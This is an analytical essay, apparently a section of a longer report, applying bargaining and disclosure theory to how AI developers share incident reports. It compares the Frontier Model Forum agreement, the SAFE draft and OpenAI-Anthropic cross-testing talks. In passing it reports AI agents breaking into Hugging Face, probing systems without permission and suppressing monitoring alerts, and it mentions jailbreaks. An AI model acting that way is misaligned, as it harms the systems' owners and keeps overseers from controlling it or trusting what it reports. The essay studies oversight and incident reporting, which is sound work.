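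In the model, each player learns its type and then chooses a *device*. The device determines what the player will do and whether it will disclose its type, and both can depend on which devices the others have chosen. For example, A's device might disclose A's record and carry out the agreed exchange if B uses the matching device, and otherwise disclose nothing and refuse to exchange. B's device does the same. Each device responds to the identity of the other device, which is fixed, and not to what the other device does. This avoids the circularity that "I will disclose if you do" could create, where neither side can settle its own decision before the other's.

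DiGiovanni and Clifton's main result is a *folk theorem*, the name economists give to results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The equilibrium payoffs of their game are exactly those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*. The second condition requires every type of each player to expect at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as harshly as possible. In symbols, a payoff x meets the condition if the other players have a policy τ such that, for every type of player j,

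x(tj) ≥ max E[uj(t, aj, τ) | tj],

where the maximum is over player j's own actions.

The proof is short. If everyone uses the prescribed devices, they all learn each other's types and carry out the agreed outcome. If one player switches to another device, the others still disclose their types to each other, but they tell the deviator nothing and carry out the punishment. The deviator can then expect no more than the right-hand side of the condition, so it has no reason to switch. The others must keep the deviator uninformed because a player that knew their types might avoid the worst of the punishment.

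Any ex post efficient outcome that satisfies the condition is therefore an equilibrium, even one that would not be an equilibrium if the parties could only make unverifiable claims about their types. In an earlier model by Forges (2013), players can commit but can't verifiably disclose, so equilibrium payoffs must also satisfy incentive constraints. The devices in Peters and Szentes (2012) disclose types unconditionally, so a player that wants to punish a deviator has already revealed its own type and become easier to exploit, which reduces the set of equilibria.

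#### Why ordinary disclosure can fail

Voluntary disclosure sometimes leads to full openness without any of these mechanisms. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example of two countries on the verge of war to show why that isn't always enough. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little territory, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows the weak point is in one of two locations, and an attack is worth the risk only if it learns which. Because an inspection would reveal the location and lead to an attack, country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war over the low offer.

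An incident log can combine useful and dangerous information in the same way. Suppose B's logs prove that its record would help A, but also show which of B's safeguards is still broken. A could use the broken safeguard to win over B's customers, so B would want to disclose the logs only if A had already committed not to exploit the weakness. A conditional device can impose this condition because it reads both what the other device will do and what it will disclose.

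#### What the theorem leaves undetermined

The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be equilibria, but it doesn't predict which terms the players will agree on. In the running example, the worst A can do to B is refuse to exchange, which leaves B with zero, so every contingent contract that gives each type a positive payoff is an equilibrium. That includes Myerson's terms, the flat fee, the wasteful ex post Nash contract and a contract that pays B $1M for a short record and $8M for a long one. Refusing to exchange is an equilibrium too. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that players with several efficient and arguably fair outcomes to choose from may fail to coordinate on one. Conditional disclosure therefore can't replace a theory of bargaining, though it could help players carry out the terms they agree on.

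Efficiency also depends on strong assumptions about the technology. Each player must be able to prove its exact type or reveal nothing new, and each device must respond reliably to the others. The players need a shared source of randomness in case the agreed outcome involves a lottery.

### Programs that read each other

Devices that recognise only one exact partner are fragile. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if each cooperates when the other's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But if two developers wrote equivalent programs separately, the code would differ and the programs would defect against each other.

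Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. The simulated program may run its own simulation, and so on, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating, which ends the chain.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to private information. Their version checks whether the other program would disclose its type and then whether it would play its part in the agreed outcome. If it would do both, their program discloses its own type and plays its own part. Otherwise, it punishes the other program. With probability ε it discloses without checking, and a shared random signal makes all copies of the program take this branch together, which keeps them coordinated.

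The unconditional branch makes the program slightly exploitable. A player that deviates can gain at most

δ = u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff anyone could get in the game. In the running example u is $15M, so an ε of 1% leaves a possible gain of up to about $305,000, and an ε of 0.1% leaves about $30,000. A smaller ε makes the simulations longer. The recursion is certain to stop once two levels in a row draw the unconditional branch, and at an ε of 1% it takes about 10,000 levels on average before that happens.

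A more basic problem is that a player's source code may contain the private information it is trying to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the code that holds secrets. Alternatively, two AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other in full and report only the decisions and disclosures that the devices allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. The agents wouldn't need a mediator, because the box would only enforce secrecy and not evaluate the exchange.

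DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires. Separately trained agents might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand. Rival developers that can't agree on how to exchange incident reports may find this coordination just as hard.

### What a trusted intermediary could reproduce

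An escrow agent can do part of what the devices do by holding both reports and releasing them only when agreed conditions are met. A and B each deposit their reports. If both arrive and pass inspection, the agent calculates the payment and releases both reports at the same time. If one is missing, the agent returns the other without showing it to the rival. Neither party has to disclose first, and the contract can set any of the payments discussed so far.

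A conditional device binds what a player does after the release as well as what it discloses, but an escrow agent can't stop A from using B's logs to approach B's customers. At best, the agent can hold a deposit that A forfeits if it is caught. If B expects to lose more from such misuse than the deposit would cover, it may stay out of the exchange, just as the country with the weak point keeps out the inspectors.

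The escrow agent also can't tell from a deposit whether it is complete. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a player that planned to hide some of its evidence would be using a different device, and the others would see this and refuse to disclose. But an escrow agent sees only the reports B hands over, not how B chose them, so the contract must still ensure that B doesn't gain by showing less, unless the agent can also search B's logs.

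Access of that kind would bring an intermediary much closer to the idealised device, but it would also make a leak more damaging, because the intermediary would hold everything in both companies' files, including incidents that neither had agreed to share. A secure box could in principle delete what it had read, but a human examiner would still remember the documents after returning them.

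## Existing and proposed sharing agreements compared with the predictions

Six large AI developers already share some safety information under a 2025 agreement, and two further arrangements were discussed in 2026. Whoever drafted them faced the same choices as A and B: who takes part, what each party must share, whether the terms depend on what a record contains, what happens if a party stays silent, and who checks.

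Research on incident reporting covers most of these choices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares systems on seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports, how the duty to report is enforced, and whether reporters stay anonymous. The seven dimensions don't include what a reporter gets in return. Leaving this out makes sense for one-way notices to an authority, but what each side gets in return is the main question when rivals bargain.

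### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All the Forum's members signed its agreement in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and the information must fall into one of three categories:

- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
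- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

The Forum has no separate category for incident reports. Logs of agents breaking into another company would probably count as evidence of a capability of concern, but it is less clear which category would cover a model that files a real visa application by mistake. The categories also limit what members may share but don't require them to share anything. In its public descriptions, the Forum mentions no minimum contribution and no penalty for not sharing.

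The agreement does restrict what members do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. B needed this kind of promise when A could learn about a broken safeguard from B's logs and exploit it. But managers can't forget what they have read about a rival's model, and it would be hard to prove that they had misused it.

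In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which by the Forum's own assessment have helped firms make their models safer. The document doesn't give the number of items, name the contributors or mention incident logs.

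The sharing dilemma described earlier predicts that members of a voluntary scheme with no penalties will share nothing, so it matters what they did share. Disclosing a jailbreak does a developer little harm, because often an outsider invented it, it may work on several companies' models, and it reveals little about how well the developer controls its own agents. In Stein's model of conversations between competitors, a developer passes on a finding if the chance of a useful reply exceeds the harm from sharing, measured as a fraction of the finding's value. A 20% chance of a reply is enough if that harm is 10%, but not if the finding is an embarrassing internal failure and the harm is 60%. The Forum's results are therefore good evidence that rivals will exchange information when disclosure does them little harm, but weak evidence that they will share more damaging incident reports.

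The agreement was 16 months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and similar incidents at other developers came to light only after news of the attack broke. Members may have been withholding those incidents from the channel, or they may not have discovered them yet.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies. As of late June 2026, its *FMF Information Sharing* listed no amendment to the agreement.

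### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance, would impose much more definite duties. The alliance formed in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists the main drafters as Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which was a victim of the breach.

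Under the draft, members would report any incident in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Axios notes that the duty applies whatever the system's intent, even if the model believed it was in a simulation. The duty also covers certain near-misses. Members would have to preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and the credentials it used.

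The deadlines come in stages, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible, or within 72 hours if customers' data may be exposed | Tells those affected |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative limits allow |
| 90 days | Reports on the repair |

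The Forum has warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if investigators are expected to know the cause already. SAFE's stages partly avoid this problem, since a developer could report the event in the first week and the fix three months later.

Under SAFE, a member's duties depend on what happened, but every member would be rewarded with the same warnings and recommendations, whether it had contributed one minor near-miss or the logs of a serious breach. The Linux Foundation describes the purpose as learning, not blame or enforcement, and the published summaries contain no mention of a penalty for a member that reports nothing.

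The duty to tell those affected would partly take the place of a penalty. If an agent breaks into another company's system and that company finds out, the developer can't easily pretend that nothing happened. Near-misses are the easiest reports to leave out because no outside company knows about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports because they never become public otherwise.

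SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance does not appear to have adopted it since. On 9 October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not on the alliance's member list. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum.

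Non-members would benefit from SAFE too, because it would publish much of what it learned. In the sharing dilemma, a rival's report is worth 8 and sharing one's own costs 5, so a developer that joins gains 3. Suppose an outsider could get a fraction f of the 8 by reading what SAFE publishes. Joining pays only if

3 > 8f,

which means that f must be below 37.5%. The more SAFE publishes, the more it helps the public and the less reason a developer has to join.

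The four absent companies may have other reasons for staying out. The alliance campaigns for open-source AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money from closed models. All four also already have a channel in the Forum. When an interviewer asked why OpenAI was absent, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds of companies were awaiting approval, according to Tech.eu, but he didn't say that OpenAI was one of them. He also conceded that some companies will always ask whether sharing is in their interest.

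### What the aviation system offers its reporters

SAFE's drafters modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. People who work in aviation send the system confidential accounts of mistakes and near-misses, and NASA analyses them for the whole industry. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* attributes the system's success to three protections: NASA, not the aviation regulator, holds the reports; NASA removes names before reports enter the database; and reporters get legal immunity from enforcement action. According to TinyFish, the system has received more than a million reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity.

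A party that can hide a damaging report needs an incentive to disclose it, such as immunity. Immunity can make a pilot who has broken a rule and fears a penalty better off reporting than staying silent. Axios reports that SAFE, by contrast, offers no formal *safe harbor* (legal protection for companies that voluntarily disclose an incident) and relies instead on the security industry's habit of sharing.

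It would be difficult to copy the aviation system fully. There are so many pilots that removing a name usually hides who wrote the report. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a log could easily identify one of them by its tools or its model's writing style. The reporter would also usually be a company, and a public authority might be reluctant to promise a company immunity for a breach that harmed others. A narrower promise would partly achieve the same result. For example, the law could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the incident by other means.

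### The cross-testing talks between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed an arrangement that would have avoided some of the problems with withheld reports. Rai (2026) relayed the reported terms on 22 September in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would use an *API* (an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model) to test the other's commercial models for weaknesses and unexpected behaviour, and would keep none of the data.

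Sources disagree about the deal's status. Rai described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on another outlet's summary. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, fits Ehsan's version better, because its headline is in the past tense and it traces the idea to before that summer's incidents. The companies do not appear to have announced a signing by mid-November.

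A developer that tests its rival's model gathers its own evidence, so the rival can't hide a failure by withholding a report. But the tests would have covered only commercial models, and the Hugging Face attack involved OpenAI's internal experimental models. OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with such models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Cross-testing would therefore have produced new information without giving access to existing records.

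Ehsan suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail. The tester learns where its rival's model is weak and could also use the answers it collects to train a cheaper imitation (*distillation*). The ban on keeping data was presumably meant to prevent distillation, but it would also leave the tester with little evidence if the rival disputed a finding.

Another reason is liability. Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer and has proposed something similar, said that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. In the bargaining models, a rival's report benefits whoever receives it. But if the report also proves that the recipient knew about a fault, its value could be negative for a company that has to launch on schedule. Suppose a report is worth 8 to a developer but adds an expected legal cost of 4. After its own sharing cost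 of 5, the developer would lose 1 from the exchange. If the legal cost were above 8, the developer would turn down the report even without a sharing cost.

### The three arrangements side by side

| | Forum agreement | SAFE draft | Cross-testing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Signed March 2025 | Open for comment | Apparently unsigned |
| **Parties** | Six developers | Member organisations of many kinds | OpenAI and Anthropic |
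| **What a party must provide** | No published minimum | Defined incidents and certain near-misses | Access to commercial models |
| **Does its reward depend on what it provides?** | Not in any published term | No | Not in any reported term |
| **If a party stays silent** | No published penalty | No reported penalty, but victims may speak up | The tester can still find faults |
| **Who checks** | The members that receive the information | SAFE's reviewers, using preserved evidence | The rival |

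None of the three has an examiner with a published right to search a developer's files for missing reports. The nearest equivalent comes from outside them. METR, a non-profit research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research and has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so one organisation has looked into incidents at both companies. In November, ITPro reported that OpenAI would give another evaluator, Apollo Research, access to flagged behaviour and records of interventions for selected models. An examiner of incident records would need similar access, although the purpose of Apollo's is to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers.

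The companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and publish, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, which is also its business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An examiner who set prices would be even more tempted to favor a client. Under the Myerson terms, B gets $1M more if the examiner classifies its record as about long-running agents, so A would have good reason to object to an examiner who depended on B for work.

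A joint institution might eventually handle the sharing of incident reports. ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an independent standards body, which they hoped to open by early 2027. The companies had not decided whether it would evaluate models itself.

### How the law changes what the parties bargain over

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, require reports of certain serious AI incidents to public authorities. New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty, though the triggers, deadlines and recipients differ across the three laws. None requires a developer to share its records with a rival, but they can still affect a private exchange because they change what each side gets if the talks fail.

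A legal duty to report incidents can make private sharing more attractive. In the sharing dilemma, disclosure costs a developer $3M in staff time, legal exposure and reputation, plus $2M in lost business. If a law makes both developers file their reports with an authority, and filing alone accounts for $2M of that $3M, each developer loses the $2M even if the talks fail. Sharing with the rival then costs only $3M more, so an exchange adds $5M to each side's payoff instead of $3M.

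The effect reverses if sharing itself triggers a legal duty. If telling a rival about a near-miss also required a developer to report it, at an added cost of $4M, sharing would cost $9M and bring in $8M, so the developer would keep quiet. The Forum likewise advises against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations.

A law that exposes only one party's record shifts bargaining power. Suppose A's incident meets the legal threshold and B's doesn't, and the authority publishes A's report in full. B then gets the $8M for nothing and A bears the $5M cost. Only B's report is left to trade, which is worth $8M to A and costs B $5M to share. If both are risk neutral, they split the $3M gain equally at a price of $6.5M. A ends up with −$3.5M and B with $9.5M, whereas a swap would have given each of them $3M. The total is $6M in both cases. The shift would be much smaller if the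 authority kept A's filing confidential or published only a summary.

The law can also make a record verifiable sooner. A filing creates a dated copy outside the developer's control, so an examiner with access to the authority's files could check whether a developer had left a reported incident out of an exchange. For bargaining, a confidential filing works better than a public one because it does not reveal the record to the rival before the two sign, so they can still insure each other. However, the insurance was worth only about $16,000 in the running example, and the public may gain far more from early publication. Near-misses below the reporting threshold would remain as easy to hide as before.

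Developers face legal risk from general laws as well as the reporting laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes at the company and take away profits from the allegedly risky practices. The Attorney General used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. This might lead other developers to publish less, but that carries legal risk too, because the state also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

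The case also shows how hard it can be to obtain a complete record. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the claim is accurate, a private examiner would need stronger access rights than the state's subpoenas have provided so far.

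Even a cooperative developer can disclose only the incidents it knows about. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. If an examiner had asked OpenAI during those days for all known incidents, an honest answer would have left out the most important one.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

Some developers worry about competition law because rivals can use shared information to restrict competition. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety, according to Business Today. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one. He cited airlines as an example of competitors that help each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

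Lehane's position has some support from the Forum, whose members had by then shared information for a year and a half under procedures designed to comply with antitrust law. But the Forum's director was less confident that the rules were clear. He told a congressional subcommittee in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also wanted to know when the public could get information that companies give agencies voluntarily.

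Even a small legal risk can stop an exchange. In the sharing dilemma, each developer gains $3M, and a 5% chance of a $60M penalty would cancel that gain. Clear guidance would lower the chance of a penalty, and a waiver would remove it for whatever the waiver covers.

The two companies may also have had different kinds of coordination in mind. Lehane spoke days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. An agreement between rivals to slow down their products is much closer to what antitrust law normally forbids than an exchange of failure logs is. Both companies could therefore be right, since a wider agreement could need the waiver Anthropic wants even if, as OpenAI holds, sharing logs does not.

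Exchanging logs could raise competition concerns if a report revealed a delayed launch, because the rival could use that information to set its prices and output. The developers could reduce the risk by having the examiner remove launch dates and customer names, which the rival doesn't need to fix a fault.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. It would probably cover most of the incidents discussed here. In September, Claims Journal reported, citing an unnamed source, that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI measure before the end of the year.

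### Why the known terms depend so little on content

The theory predicts an outcome for each state, but no published or reported term in these arrangements gives a developer more for a more useful record. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a contingent contract is a list of payoffs, which can vary by state without conditional clauses. Suppose A and B swap records, and the swap always helps both equally. Each then gets $6M when the total is $12M, $4.5M when it is $9M and $7.5M when it is $15M. If both are risk neutral, this swap is the ex post Nash contract and wastes nothing, and it doesn't require a written price.

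Large developers with similar models may be fairly close to that case. A swap fits the theory badly only if one side regularly gains much more than the other without paying for it. The Forum publishes no figures on who contributes and who benefits, so outsiders can't tell whether this happens.

Timing may matter too. The Forum's members signed a standing agreement in March 2025, more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026, and none of them could have known then whose future record would be the most useful. In the running example, if the parties bargain that early, B gets the same $4M under Nash's rule for either record. The price list appears when B already knows which record it has. But the members already had some records in 2025, so timing explains only part of the pattern.

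Some terms may be secret. The Forum has published summaries of its agreement, and the terms of the cross-testing deal come from press reports, so either could contain clauses that outsiders haven't seen. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for SAFE, whose draft anyone can read and comment on.

Drafting costs could explain why developers don't insure each other, since flat payments save A and B about $16,000 on average and a few days of lawyers' time would use that up. Drafting costs explain the missing price list less well, because a B with the more useful record would gain $0.5M by moving from a flat fee to the Myerson terms and should be willing to pay for the drafting.

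Developers may also leave the terms open until everyone has seen the records. If they then split the gains by Nash's rule, the result is the ex post Nash contract that Okada predicts. But a rival that has already read the report has little reason to pay for it (Arrow's paradox), unless an examiner still holds the full version or the rival wants to receive the next report.

The number of parties is another obstacle. If each party has two possible types, there are four states for two developers, 64 for the Forum's six members, and more than 10³⁶ for 120 organisations. A price list that depends only on each member's own record would need just 12 prices for the Forum. But the theorems behind the Myerson terms cover only two bargainers, so they don't determine what those prices should be. With more than two parties, some members could also do better by leaving to share among themselves.

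Weak enforcement may be the most important reason that sharing terms don't get worse when a developer reports bad news. If they did, developers would have an incentive to hide reports that nobody else can find. Treating everyone who shares equally, whatever their reports contain, avoids this. Weak enforcement doesn't explain why the arrangements fail to reward especially useful reports, because a developer has no reason to hide a report that would get it better terms.

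When developers expect to keep exchanging reports, the reward for sharing one may be the rival's next report. The Forum describes its exchange as reciprocal and heavily dependent on trust, which resembles the conversation between competitors that Stein describes more than a contract with agreed prices. The Forum's six developers share sensitive material in private, while a large alliance would publish general recommendations. This fits Stein's finding that more valuable ideas tend to stay within small groups, although the Forum is also small because few companies build such models.

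These explanations overlap, and the public terms aren't enough to tell them apart. The Forum's plan to share with other frontier companies may provide better evidence. A newcomer with little to offer would gain more than it gave. If the existing members asked it for money, engineering help or a minimum contribution, the value of a record would be affecting the terms. If they admitted it on the same terms as everyone else, they might not be bargaining over individual records, perhaps because each is safer when its competitors have fewer accidents.
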